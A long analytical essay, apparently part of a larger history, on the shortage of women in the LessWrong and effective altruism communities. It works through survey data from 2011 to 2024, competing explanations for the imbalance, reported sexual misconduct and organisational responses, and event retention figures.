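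The story is also evidence that the pool of potential members doesn't fully explain the imbalance. A commenter had called it a brilliant gambit, saying that fan fiction readers were mostly young women, but the LessWrong members who came through it were five sixths male. Perhaps this story had an unusually male audience for fan fiction, since it's about a boy who applies the scientific method to magic, and people recommended it in many of the same places as Yudkowsky's essays. If its readers were mostly women, then women must have been much less likely than men to go from the story to the site, or to stay long enough to take a survey.

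One argument was that the ratio would never change because members recruited their friends. Most friendships are between people of the same sex, so a mostly male group would go on recruiting men. One user calculated that the effect is weaker than it sounds. If *p* is the chance that a member's friend is of the other sex, and each round of members recruits the next entirely from friends, the gap between men's and women's shares is multiplied by 1 − 2*p* each round. With *p* = 0.1, an all-male group would produce a group that was 55% male after ten rounds.

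Starting from the 8.4% of 2011, a single round would bring the share of women among new recruits to 16.7%:

0.084 × 0.9 + 0.916 × 0.1 = 0.167

The value of 0.1 is only the user's example, but the answer is close to the 15% in the table. So friends were making LessWrong more balanced, but slowly, because only about a tenth of men and under a fifth of women had come through friends. The calculation also assumes that male and female friends are equally likely to join once they hear of the site, which is the point in dispute.

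One member said that a recent meetup in Ohio had been 31% female and that a date or partner had introduced all of the women. She thought such introductions could reduce the imbalance, but said it would be terrible to date someone in order to convert them. Another user replied that there were easier ways to attract women and that it was sexist to assume they would never come otherwise. If partners did bring many of the women who came, the man at the other meetup had some basis for his guess, but by saying it aloud he told a woman who had come for the essays that she looked like a guest.

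### Ability and autistic traits

The variability argument holds that men and women have the same average intelligence but men's scores are more spread out, so more men than women score very low or very high. It concludes that LessWrong should attract more men because it attracts high scorers. Yudkowsky included the idea on his list but warned that merely mentioning it could make a web page "burst into flames".

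The arithmetic doesn't support the theory that men's IQ scores vary more than women's as a main cause. Suppose both sexes average 100, with standard deviations of 15.5 for men and 14.5 for women. If LessWrong admitted only people with an IQ above 122, which is stricter than having an average of 122, 7.8% of men and 6.5% of women would qualify, and women would make up 45% of those eligible. Raising the bar to 138 would still leave women at 38%. For women to make up only 8.4% with a bar of 122, men's scores would have to be about twice as spread out as women's. Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist at the Wharton business school, wrote in 2017 that across nearly 4,000 studies American boys and girls did equally well in mathematics on average, with boys' scores only slightly more variable. Even Mensa, which accepts the top 2% of scorers, was a third female, according to figures that a LessWrong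 user quoted in support of the theory.

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky brought up autism. One noted that men were about four times as likely as women to have a diagnosis of autism or Asperger's syndrome. Another linked this to the theory that autism is an extreme form of a "male brain", whose milder traits might also draw people to LessWrong. It wouldn't be surprising if members scored higher than average on tests for autistic traits, as this idea predicts. But a ratio of four to one means 20% women, so even if every LessWrong member had a diagnosis and nothing else affected who joined, the forum would have had about twice as many women as Alexander counted. Doctors also miss some autistic women, so the true ratio is probably less extreme than the diagnoses suggest. Autistic traits could contribute to the shortage, partly by leading people into computing, but they can't explain most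 of it.

### Different interests

That leaves the possibility that fewer women are interested in what LessWrong offers. The best-argued exchange on this subject was about Google, not LessWrong. In 2017 a Google employee wrote a memo arguing that the company had few women mainly because men and women have different interests. Grant responded that psychological differences between the sexes are few and small, and Alexander replied on his blog. Grant answered by email, and Alexander published that answer with a further reply.

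Grant relied on a review of 128 psychological traits and behaviours, which found that 78% of the differences between men and women were small or close to zero. Alexander thought that the average hid the differences that mattered. He wrote that one could use the same method to show that men and women have nearly identical bodies, by counting arms, kidneys and so on. For the trait in question, whether people prefer working with things or with people, he cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that found a difference of *d* = 1.18, meaning that the averages for men and women were 1.18 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average man is more interested in things, relative to people, than 88% of women.

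A gap of that size would be enough to produce LessWrong's ratio. Suppose a group draws only people whose interest in things is above some cut-off. If about half of men and 13% of women pass it, women would make up 20% of the group, as they do in computer science. With a higher cut-off that 16% of men and 1.4% of women pass, women would make up 8.4%. So if people who join LessWrong have more of the same interest that leads people into programming, that interest could explain both the shortage of women in computer science and the greater shortage on LessWrong.

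However, nobody has shown that LessWrong selects its readers this way. Much of the discussion there is about people: why they misjudge risks, how they fool themselves, and what they owe each other. Alexander counts complex abstract systems as "things", and much of the Sequences treats the mind as such a system, which helps his explanation. But his definition is also broad enough to fit nearly any male-dominated subject after the fact. Somebody who reads LessWrong for the psychology isn't obviously more interested in machines than the average programmer.

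By the end of their exchange, Grant and Alexander agreed more than their titles suggest. Grant wrote that the shortage of women in tech was "about interests, not ability", but they still disagreed about where those interests come from. Grant pointed out that women's share of American computer science degrees had fallen from 37% in the mid-1980s to below 20% by 2010, much too fast for biology to explain. Alexander replied that many able women had earlier gone into programming because other professions were closed to them, and left once they could become doctors, lawyers or vets. His explanation may be right about careers, but it doesn't apply to an unpaid hobby, since being shut out of other professions is not a reason to take one up.

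Alexander's best evidence for a biological explanation came from women with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a condition that exposes them to high levels of male hormones before birth. In a study of 125 people, women with the condition had interests 0.75 standard deviations closer to the male pattern than other women did. The researchers acknowledged that the condition also affects girls' bodies and could change how people treat them, although they knew of no evidence that parents raised these girls more like boys.

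Alexander also cited figures showing that women made up 55% of computing students in Thailand, 51% in Malaysia and 41% in Iran, but only 30% in Sweden and 24% in Canada. He took this to mean that women who are free to choose follow their own interests, which differ from men's. The same figures show that no fixed trait limits women to a fifth of the places. Either way, a forum whose readers live mostly in America, Britain, Canada and Australia draws them from countries where the share is low.

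The argument about Harvey Mudd College, in California, is more relevant to whether a community can change its own ratio. Grant reported that women's share of computer science majors there had risen from about 10% to 55% in a decade. Alexander objected that the college admitted women at 2.5 times the rate of men, so it had selected them instead of changing anyone's interests. Grant answered that women's share of the whole college had hardly changed between 2013 and 2016 (47% and 46%), while their share of computer science had risen from 40% to 55%. Alexander suggested that the college might have picked women who already wanted to study computing, but later added a note that this might be wrong. Even if he was right, the college had managed to recruit those women. LessWrong doesn't select its members, but the 2011 figures suggest that where it advertises also affects its ratio.

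Interests and climate can both help explain the shortage of women, because differing interests can produce a mostly male group, which can worsen the climate for women. Alexander accepted that women in tech may face extra harassment, because in a mostly male field there are more potential harassers for each potential victim. If men behaved no worse on LessWrong than elsewhere, a woman in a group with 11 men to each woman would still get 11 times as much unwelcome attention as in a balanced group. Some women who came for the ideas might then leave because of the ratio, and from 2018 on, reports of sexual misconduct gave them a more serious reason to leave.

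## 2016 to 2020: counting readers beyond LessWrong

By early 2016, a survey of LessWrong's regular users would have missed much of the community. Several of the site's best-known writers had left for their own blogs or Facebook, and many readers had gone with them. In the next survey, 84.6% of respondents said they hadn't commented on LessWrong in the past year.

Nobody ran a survey in 2015. In March 2016 two LessWrong users, Elo and namespace, revived the series with questions based on Alexander's from 2014. The project began as namespace's market research for a website he was planning, until another user suggested that he take on the whole survey. In *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), Elo said the aim was to glimpse the "size and shape" of the Diaspora and asked readers to pass the link to friends in related circles.

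The survey stayed open until May 1 and drew 3,083 responses, about twice as many as in 2014. Namespace attributed much of the increase to the title, the LessWrong Diaspora Survey. In *HOWTO* (2017), his account of what went wrong with the next survey, he recalled that Alexander, Ozy Frantz and other bloggers had posted the link, and that some sites had promoted it without his asking. He thought the doubling was consistent with the community having moved elsewhere more than it had shrunk.

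But only a little over 1,600 of the 3,083 responses were complete. Alexander's earlier totals included no partial responses, because he used Google Forms, which records answers only when someone submits them. The fairer comparison is therefore between about 1,600 and 1,503. A few people may also appear twice, since namespace told a reader whose session had crashed to start a new form and continue from the same point.

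### More women, or a different sample

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Female at birth | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Women by identity | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Mean age | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| United States | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| White, excluding Hispanic | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| Black | 12 people | 12 people |
| Work or study in computing or AI | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Had never posted or commented | 50% | 67.5% |

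The 2016 percentages leave out people who skipped the question, which for sex was more than a fifth of the 3,083 respondents. An early release of the results counted them in the total, which put women at 12% and would have hidden the entire rise. Among those who answered, 393 were female and 2,021 male. The increase of 4.3 points since *2014 Survey Results* is about twice its margin of error of 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

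Namespace's first guess was that the Diaspora had more women than LessWrong did. To test it, he counted the people who called themselves active members of LessWrong or its meetups, and found 425 men and 66 women. He divided 66 by 425 to get 15.5%, and rejected his guess because this was close to the figure for the whole survey. To get the share of women, he should have divided by the combined total of 491, which gives 13.4%. He later corrected the mistake and changed his verdict to "maybe".

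The corrected figures support his guess. Subtracting the active members from the total leaves 1,923 other respondents, of whom 327 (17.0%) were women. That share is 3.6 points higher than among active members, just above the margin of error of 3.5. The share among active members was only 1.4 points above the 2014 figure, well within the margin of 3.4. About two thirds of the rise therefore disappears when only people active on LessWrong or at its meetups are counted. Most of the change probably came from surveying different people, though the community could also have gained a few women.

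This comparison between the two surveys is imperfect. At least 464 of the 1,923 "others" had never answered the question about membership, and some of them may have been active on LessWrong. Half of the 2014 sample were lurkers, many of whom would not have called themselves active members. It would have been better to compare lurkers and commenters separately across the two surveys. Elo's request to pass the link to friends may also have raised the share of women, since in 2011 women had been more common among people who came to LessWrong through a friend.

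The increase in women did not come from a move into less male-dominated professions. Computing's share of respondents was almost unchanged, while engineering's rose by 0.6 percentage points and mathematics' fell by 1.5. The wider survey was also barely more racially diverse. It had 80 East Asian respondents (3.3%) and 60 from the Indian subcontinent (2.5%), and one reader wondered why both groups were so much rarer than in science and technology generally. The number of black respondents was the same as in 2014, even though the sample was much larger.

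Britain (7.6%), Canada (6.0%), Australia (5.8%) and Germany (3.5%) followed the United States, much as in earlier years. The median age was 26. A reader calculated average ages of 26.8 for cisgender women and 28.7 for cisgender men, whereas Alexander had found no real age difference between women and men in 2012.

### How trimming removes small groups

The first version of namespace's analysis repeated a friend's claim that every transgender respondent was bisexual. A reader checked the public data and found 11 trans women and three trans men who had described themselves as homosexual, and one trans man who was heterosexual. Another reader tried to work out how the friend had reached that result by removing everyone who gave an implausible IQ, age or income, or left any of the three blank. That still left five homosexual trans women and a couple of people who called themselves pansexual,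 so the friend must have filtered the data more strictly or made some other mistake.

Analysts often remove extreme values because an age of 200 or an income of a trillion dollars can ruin an average. Here, the filter did harm mostly by removing people who had left answers blank. Only about a third of respondents in 2012 to 2014 had given an IQ score, so a rule that requires one removes most of the sample even if nobody lied. If each person has a one in three chance of being kept, a group of 393 women shrinks to about 131 and its averages stay roughly the same. A group of three disappears entirely 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), and a group of one disappears two times in three. An analyst who sees no exceptions in the filtered data may conclude that none exist. Sexual orientation had nothing to do with IQ or income, so there was no reason to apply the filter to that question.

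Small groups could also be overcounted, because some people used them to make jokes or objections. Of the 156 respondents who chose "other" as their gender, Namespace judged from their written answers that 90 to 96 had answered seriously. Another 21 had written some version of "male", often to protest that other genders don't exist, and one person claimed to be an attack helicopter. He divided 90 by all 3,083 responses, got 2.9%, and concluded that this group was smaller than the group of trans men and trans women. But he had calculated the transgender percentage from only those who answered, and the "other" group was in fact slightly larger, with 90 people compared with 88.

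He made the same mistake when he reported that the share of students had fallen from 36.8% to 31.4%. He got 31.4% by dividing 968 students by 3,083 respondents, hundreds of whom had quit the survey before reaching the question. Among those still answering at that point, around 40% were students. But respondents could now tick more than one kind of work, so it is unclear whether the share rose or fell.

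Readers could find such errors because namespace published his code and data. One noticed that a group of blog readers in the output files had an average age of 2.4.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Namespace ran the next survey in the autumn of 2017. According to *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017), he wanted to know how the community felt about LessWrong 2.0, a project to relaunch the site, and he dropped "Diaspora" from the survey's title. About 300 people finished the survey.

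When namespace asked people why they hadn't taken the survey, some in a chat room for Slate Star Codex readers said it wasn't about them because they had no connection with LessWrong, even though they had read the Sequences. Many hadn't heard of the survey, since Alexander and most of the other bloggers had not linked to it this time. The most common complaint was its length, which became obvious when it was moved to a single long page. Then the software began showing most visitors a false error message saying their responses could not be saved, and namespace ended the survey.

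Finished surveys fell from 1,600 to 300 in eighteen months, which shows how much the sample depended on the survey's title. If namespace had published a sex ratio for 2017, it would have described people who cared about LessWrong's revival and were patient enough to work through the software's problems, so nobody could have safely compared it with the 2016 figure.

In 2020 a user called B Jacobs put together a much shorter survey of 32 questions. At the start of the announcement, *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey* (2020), B Jacobs warned that this was not a return of the old annual series. The moderators left the post off the front page, and one almost daily reader of LessWrong missed it. Under *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (2020), a member of the site's team explained that they had planned their own survey for about April, but the pandemic had changed their priorities.

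Jacobs got 61 responses. A random sample of that size would include about seven women if 12% of readers were women, as in the 2014 survey, and about ten at the 2016 level. Chance could easily move the first number to anywhere between three and twelve, so no result in that range could have shown whether the 2016 rise in the share of women had lasted. Jacobs's question about race allowed only one answer and had no "other" option, which makes it a poor match for the earlier surveys. One reader worried that the published spreadsheet might let people identify individual respondents, a real danger with so few.

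### The readers of Slate Star Codex

Alexander was also running far larger surveys on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. About 5,500 people answered in early 2017 (*SSC Survey 2017 Results*), 8,171 in 2019 (*SSC Survey Results 2019*) and 8,043 in 2020 (*SSC Survey Results 2020*). The first survey after the blog returned as Astral Codex Ten had 7,341 respondents (*ACX Survey Results 2022*). The blog was also the most popular Diaspora community in the 2016 survey. Of the 1,950 people who answered the question about communities, 832 said they were active there, compared with 353 for LessWrong.

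The surveys were open to even casual readers. *Preregistration Of Hypotheses For The SSC Survey* (2017) invited anyone who had read at least one post to take the 2018 survey. In *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey* (2018), Alexander urged people not to stay away because they didn't feel like regulars. Most respondents only read the blog, and in 2017 just 99 of 5,335 commented at least once a week. Reading the blog also didn't make someone a rationalist. The 2017 form asked separately which communities people belonged to and what they thought of the rationalists, and even in 2025 only about 12% of respondents said outright that they were rationalists or "Less Wrongers".

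The average reader in 2017 was 30.6 years old, two and a half years older than the average respondent to the 2016 LessWrong survey. Median income was $57,000, or $75,000 excluding students, homemakers, the unemployed and the few who reported more than a million. Alexander published the answers on sex, country and education as charts. He also added a comparison group, which the LessWrong surveys had never had, by paying 100 British and American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to fill in nearly the same form.

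These workers were 68% male and 72% white. Alexander found them "much closer to representative" than his readers, who must therefore have been more male and more white. The sample was only 100 people, so the 95% interval for the share of women runs from about 24% to 42%. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the shortage of women in such surveys comes from who fills in long online forms, whatever the blog's subject or tone. Gay, bisexual, transgender and asexual people were about as common among the workers as among the readers, which surprised Alexander.

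The 2017 results are also relevant to the old argument about autism. Among readers, 4% reported a formal diagnosis and another 12% suspected that they were autistic. Among the workers, nobody had a diagnosis and 4% suspected that they were autistic. The readers probably did have more autistic traits, but not nearly enough to explain a large shortage of women. If 16% of a group were autistic, with four men to every woman among them, and the other 84% were evenly split, women would still make up 45% of the group.

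Having thousands of respondents makes it possible to look at subgroups. Alexander asked readers to place themselves on a political scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). People who never commented averaged 4.5, while those who commented many times a week averaged 6.3. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 45 people, but a survey the size of LessWrong's in 2014 would have found about 13 at the same rate. Anyone who judged the readership by its most frequent commenters would have thought it much further to the right than it was. Judging LessWrong's sex ratio by its most visible members could be misleading in the same way, since a few regular writers were far more visible than everyone else.

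With 8,171 respondents, the margin of sampling error for a share of 12% is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, but a larger sample doesn't correct wrong answers. In 2019, 497 people (6.3%) said they were enlightened in the literal Buddhist sense. Some of them defended this at length in the comments, and others were presumably joking or careless. A reader who took the 2020 survey on a phone reported giving an extreme answer by accident.

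## 2018 to 2023: reports of sexual misconduct and attempts to keep and recruit women

Alexander had thought that women in mostly male fields might face more harassment, and he tested this in the 2018 survey of his blog's readers, which 8,077 people answered. He registered in advance his predictions that women in science, technology and other traditionally male fields would report more sexual harassment at work than other women, and that men in those fields would admit to committing about as much of it as other men.

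Both predictions were wrong. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results* (2018), Alexander reported that 12% of the 212 women in traditionally male fields said someone had sexually harassed or assaulted them at work, compared with 25% of the 161 women in more balanced fields. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (*p* = 0.002). Men in the male fields also admitted to less harassment or assault.

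Alexander warned that the results fit his existing opinions and asked readers to check his data. Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Survey Harassment Rates* (2018) quotes a reader who did, and who found almost no correlation (0.01) across fields between the share of women who reported harassment and the share of men who admitted to it. Alexander had said that the two rates matched, and used this to argue that rude customers couldn't explain the differences between fields. The reader confirmed most of the other results, and the comparison between 12% and 25% doesn't depend on that correlation.

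The comparison is still hard to interpret. Alexander asked whether people had ever been harassed at work, so the figure for programming could include a programmer who was harassed in a restaurant job ten years earlier. He also let respondents decide what counted as harassment. He noted that other surveys' estimates of the share of women harassed at work ranged from 12% to 85%, largely because the surveys worded the question differently. Fields with more harassment at work also had more outside it (a correlation of 0.81), which led him to think that most of the differences between fields came from the people in them and not from workplace culture.

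Above all, Alexander was comparing occupations, and a low rate among women in technology is weak evidence about a community where people may work, live and sleep with one another. He later used the same survey to compare 99 women who identified as effective altruists with 270 who didn't. Of the effective altruists, 18% reported harassment at work and 57% outside it, compared with 20% and 61% of the others. With samples this small, the true rate outside work could have been anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 7 points higher for effective altruists than for the others. Most of the incidents had probably happened outside effective altruism. Among Californian women, who were more likely to be involved in the community in person, the effective altruists reported more harassment than the others, but those samples were even smaller. Alexander doubted that the figures supported any conclusion.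 Both groups also read a blog popular with rationalists, so the comparison might not have shown a problem common among rationalists.

### The investigations of 2023

On February 3, 2023, TIME published the accounts of seven women connected with effective altruism, who alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts with others involved and with people the women had told soon afterwards, and compared them with messages and documents from the time. It didn't name the accused men.

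One woman said that when she was a 22-year-old student, a prominent AI researcher nearly twice her age told her that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. A former partner of the researcher alleged that he once tried to assault her while she slept. Another woman flew to Britain for a job interview and found she was expected to stay at the home of the influential man who had arranged it, where he made a sexual remark to her. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal EA gatherings tried three times in a year to talk her into joining polyamorous groups, and shamed or pressured her when she declined.

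Several of the women blamed the community as well as the men, citing its shortage of women, its mixing of jobs with sex and friendship, and its overlap with the rationalists. Some also objected to how people had weighed their accusations. Two women made accusations of sexual misconduct against a man who helped run a shared house in San Francisco. He denied the accusations. The police confirmed that both women had filed reports but gave no further details.

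The other residents discussed the accusations in a shared document. One assumed that between 1% and 10% of people had committed sexual assault, and calculated a 27% to 96% probability that they were living with someone who had done something horrible. These figures match the chance that a group of about 31 people includes at least one offender (1 − 0.99³¹ is 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is 96%). But the residents needed to judge whether this man had done what two women said he did, and the calculation left out the women's testimony.

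About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the others included rationalists and AI researchers, so the case can't be attributed to either movement alone. Bloomberg's investigation, also from early 2023, dealt more directly with the rationalists. One woman recalled a rationalist man introducing her to another as "perfect ratbait". She had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders in the community, but when she asked about them, her peers dismissed the allegations as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later reported an AI researcher she had dated to the San Francisco police for sexual misconduct. The same people may have spoken to both publications, so the numbers of accusers can't be added together.

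### What the organisations confirmed and changed

One of the men TIME had described was on the British board of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA community. He resigned in February 2023. EV's British and American boards hired a law firm to investigate him and CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people in EA. The boards published their conclusions in 2024.

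The boards found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, sometimes after a member of the Community Health team had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he had continued unwanted contact after being asked to stop. He accepted that the findings were broadly accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions, but the finding about unwanted contact confused him. To protect the women's anonymity, only the boards and their legal teams saw the full report. The findings are strong evidence about him, but they neither confirm nor refute the accounts about other people.

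EV banned him from its activities for two years and required him to take training on sexual misconduct before returning. The boards found that the employee who had handled the complaints was his friend, that few people checked her decisions, and that the Community Health team had no clear rule about when to tell the boards. The full boards had learned of his conduct only after TIME's article. They judged the team's mistakes unintentional and disciplined nobody for them, but ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case. The boards also began asking the team about people before appointing them as board members.

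In the comments on EV's announcement, a colleague argued that the man had failed to understand other people's feelings and was not a manipulator. Another commenter replied that a skilled manipulator who charmed men and harassed women would have made the same impression on a male colleague. She thought the testimony should barely change anyone's mind, though others gave it some weight. The same problem arises whenever a community relies on an accused man's friends to judge his character, which is a good reason to have someone else handle the complaint.

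The new policies didn't prevent another serious failure at CEA. In November 2024 an employee wrote a document containing intimate details about a colleague and sent it to several people without her consent. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 staff eventually had access to it. Senior managers who received it did nothing to protect her for about nine months. An outside investigator later found that she had suffered sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The chief executive apologised, and CEA hired a human resources manager and introduced another policy.

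The woman announced in *Discrimination in AI safety* (Lorenz, 2026) that she and two other women were collecting confidential accounts of harassment and discrimination in AI safety and EA. They plan to ask funders to require minimum standards from the groups they fund. That would help where an organisation has no procedure, but CEA already had one and its managers didn't act on it.

### Whether misconduct was more common than elsewhere

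The CEA employee who dealt with complaints told TIME that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She doubted that anyone could say whether EA was worse than the rest of society, because EA has no list of members and some of the accused had only attended an event years before. The women who spoke to TIME thought the problem was especially bad in EA, because people who believed they were saving the world could excuse how they treated those around them.

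In 2026 a member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, estimated the rate of sexual misconduct in EA. CEA had described 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and he judged that three to six clearly involved sexual misconduct. He divided those by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 active members, which gave 0.03% to 0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT had reported rates of 0.6% to 2% for all disclosures and 0.09% to 0.17% for formal investigations. He concluded that the evidence didn't show EA to be unusually bad.

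His calculation doesn't show that EA is unusually good, either, because it uses rates of reporting, which rise when people trust whoever receives the reports. He gave the example of Durham University, which ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier. A woman who replied to him said that men had behaved inappropriately towards her at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended, and at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She had reported none of these incidents, partly because the mixture of work and social life in EA left her unsure what the rules were, so his calculation would not count them.

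To make a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask people in EA, rationalists and a similar group outside both the same questions about the same recent period. Until someone does this, the case for better procedures rests on the failures investigators have confirmed, which would need fixing whatever the rate of misconduct elsewhere.

### Whether women leave or never arrive

The best figures on retention come from EA events in London between June 2016 and March 2018. The organisers kept attendance records and inferred people's sex mainly from their names, which probably led to a few mistakes.

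| Events attended | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 681 | 601 | 46.9% |
| At least 2 | 208 | 120 | 36.6% |
| At least 4 | 94 | 37 | 28.2% |
| At least 7 | 44 | 12 | 21.4% |

Nearly as many women as men came to a first event, but at every stage after that, women were about two thirds as likely as men to continue. Only 20% of the women came to a second event, compared with 31% of the men, a gap more than twice its margin of error. Of those who had been to at least two events, 31% of women and 45% of men reached four. Of those who had been to four, 32% of women and 47% of men reached seven.

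By the fourth event, women's share of attendees was close to their 26.9% share of respondents in the 2020 survey of effective altruists. The shortage of women among regulars in London therefore came mostly from women who attended and then stopped coming. The pattern may be different among rationalists, but LessWrong has no reliable figures on how long women stayed.

It's less clear why women stopped coming in London. The proportion of men at their first event doesn't seem to have put them off, because women who never returned had started at events that were on average 49% female, compared with 45% for those who did return. Socials were more male than talks and reading groups, whether or not they were in pubs. In later interviews, women mostly mentioned how much time events took up. They had occasionally experienced sexual harassment and disliked hearing anti-feminist views, but said neither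 was a major factor in whether they attended. The interviewer said the next step should be to interview women who had stopped coming, who were most likely to give a different answer.

If women had returned after their first event at the same rate as men, about 64 more of them would have come to a second. It's hard to believe that harassment at talks and reading groups drove away that many women in under two years. Harassment may matter more among the regulars, who are fewer and have closer ties to the community. In 2023 CEA's Community Health team interviewed about 40 people and analysed survey data for a project on gender-related experiences. Three years later, the forum member who calculated the complaint rates could find no published results.

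### Proposed remedies

At EAGxRotterdam, an EA conference in the Netherlands, about 60 people, some 40 of them women, discussed in November 2022 how to attract more women to EA. The organisers, Bakker and Bos, divided them into groups of five and gave them 15 minutes to suggest causes of the gender imbalance and 15 more to suggest solutions. The groups proposed recruiting in fields with more women, inviting more female speakers, mentoring women, training discussion leaders and publishing a code of conduct. Some wanted a rule that women could ask men out at events but men couldn't ask women. Others thought EA should pay more attention to feminist scholarship and to causes other than AI.

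Bakker and Bos presented these as ideas to discuss. Some participants had known about EA for only a few weeks, and the published list doesn't show how many people supported each proposal. One commenter thought the ratio could hardly change while EA drew its members from a few male-dominated fields. Another replied that the London figures showed recruitment wasn't the problem there. A third suggested that they could both be right if the women who came to a first event had studied different subjects from the men, and people who had studied the women's subjects were less likely to return. Nobody can check this with the London records, because they don't include fields of study.

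One reader of the London figures suggested recruiting more men instead, since each new man was more likely to stay. Others replied that the movement would then lose talented people, and that this might be hard to reverse because women who were put off might still think badly of EA years later.

Neither the Rotterdam session nor the London study tested a remedy, but organisers could do so fairly easily using attendance records. They could randomly assign new women to either a mentor or the usual welcome, then compare how many returned. They would need about 290 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 20% to 30%. London's events attracted 601 women in 21 months, so one city could have run the trial in less than two years.

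## 2022 to 2026: the revived census and the latest figures

LessWrong has no attendance records like those from London, so the census is the only way to tell whether its share of women has changed. Screwtape has run one every year since 2022, and the latest results are for 2024. He set the 2025 census to close on January 8, 2026. In the announcement, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), he welcomed people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly as a control group. He put the basic demographic questions near the start so that people could answer those in five minutes and stop.

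| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Female at birth | 21 of 183 (11.5%) | 58 of 544 (10.7%) | 23 of 274 (8.4%) |
| Cisgender women | 18 (9.8%) | 52 (9.6%) | 18 (6.6%) |
| Transgender women | 6 (3.3%) | 32 (5.9%) | 14 (5.1%) |
| Women by identity | 24 (13.1%) | 84 (15.5%) | 32 (11.7%) |
| Cisgender men | 152 (83.1%) | 411 (75.8%) | 220 (80.6%) |
| Transgender men | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 2 (0.7%) |
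| Non-binary or other | 7 (3.8%) | 44 (8.1%) | 19 (7.0%) |
| Mean age | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Median age | 28 | 29 | 31 |
| United States | 51.1% | 49.6% | 49.3% |
| White, excluding Hispanic | 82.7% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Black | no figure | 4 people | 4 people |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 72.3% | 69.5% | 70.4% |

The percentages leave out people who skipped the question.

### The share of women

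The share of respondents who were female at birth fell from 11.5% to 10.7% and then to 8.4%, the same figure as in 2011. Two consecutive falls alone are weak evidence of a steady decline, because three different numbers in random order would be in descending order one time in six.

The larger drop, between 2023 and 2024, is a job for a two-proportion test. The test starts from the assumption that the true share was the same in both years, and compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce:

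- Combined share: (58 + 23) / (544 + 274) = 81 / 818, or 9.9%.
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.099 × 0.901 × (1/544 + 1/274)), or 2.2 percentage points.
- *z*, the gap divided by its standard error: 2.3 / 2.2, or about 1.0.

If the share of women had not changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten. Analysts usually treat a difference as real only if that probability is below one in twenty. At the 2023 rate, about 29 of the 274 people in the 2024 sample would have been female, six more than there were. The fall would have met the one-in-twenty threshold only if the sample had included 17 women or fewer.

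The formula assumes that different people answered each year, but some answered in both. Since they presumably gave the same sex each time, chance could have changed the result by less than the formula assumes. But even if all 140 respondents in 2024 who had taken an earlier census had taken the 2023 one, *z* would be only about 1.3.

None of this proves the share stayed the same. Screwtape would have needed about 2,600 respondents in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Only the 2016 survey came close.

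The mix of respondents had also changed. People who had never taken a census before fell from 349 to 119, while repeat respondents fell only from 166 to 140. Screwtape had promoted the 2023 census more widely, and 91 people found it on Discord. If women were more common among first-time respondents, their share would have dropped even if none had left LessWrong. The published totals don't break down sex by earlier participation, but an analyst could check this in the public files.

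Adding the three censuses together gives a steadier figure of 102 women among 1,001 answers, or 10.2%, though this counts some people more than once. That share is almost the same as in 2012 and 2013, and six points below the 16.2% of 2016. The drop fits the view that the 2016 survey found more women mainly because it reached more of the Diaspora, but some of the women who answered in 2016 may also have left since.

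### Transgender and non-binary respondents

Transgender women made up 44% of the women by gender identity in the 2024 census, up from 14% in 2014, so the count of women now depends much more on whether the question asks about gender identity or sex.

Across the three recent censuses, 14.0% of respondents were women by identity, compared with 11.6% in 2014. Transgender women account for all of the increase, rising from 1.6% to 5.2% of respondents. Cisgender women went from 10.0% to 8.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Accurate reports of the census can therefore disagree about whether women have become more common on LessWrong since 2014, depending on whether they count transgender women.

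The transgender share began growing before the revival. Alexander's list for 2011 had seven transgender respondents out of 1,090. By 2016 there were 88, a little under 4% of those who answered, and the three recent censuses combined had 57 out of 998, or 5.7%. Transgender women went from about one respondent in 60 to one in 19. Screwtape saw no more than a slight wiggle when he charted gender over the years, but his chart also included cisgender men, at three quarters or more of respondents, and a rise of four points barely shows on that scale.

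The non-binary figures are harder to compare. The published results for 2022 have only "other", while those for 2023 list "non-binary" separately. The combined share rose from 3.8% to 8.1% between those years, which is too fast to reflect a real change in the readership. Some people may have ticked "non-binary" who would not have ticked "other", and the wider publicity in 2023 may have reached different people. A few of the "other" answers, such as "goth", are jokes or at least hard to classify.

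Part of the long-term rise probably reflects a wider change, since more young people in Western countries now describe themselves as transgender or non-binary than in 2011. The kind of person who fills in long online surveys may also affect the figures. Transgender people were about as common among the 100 paid workers in Alexander's 2017 survey as among his readers, but this is weak evidence because only three of the workers were transgender, and the share in the population they came from could easily be 1% or 8%.

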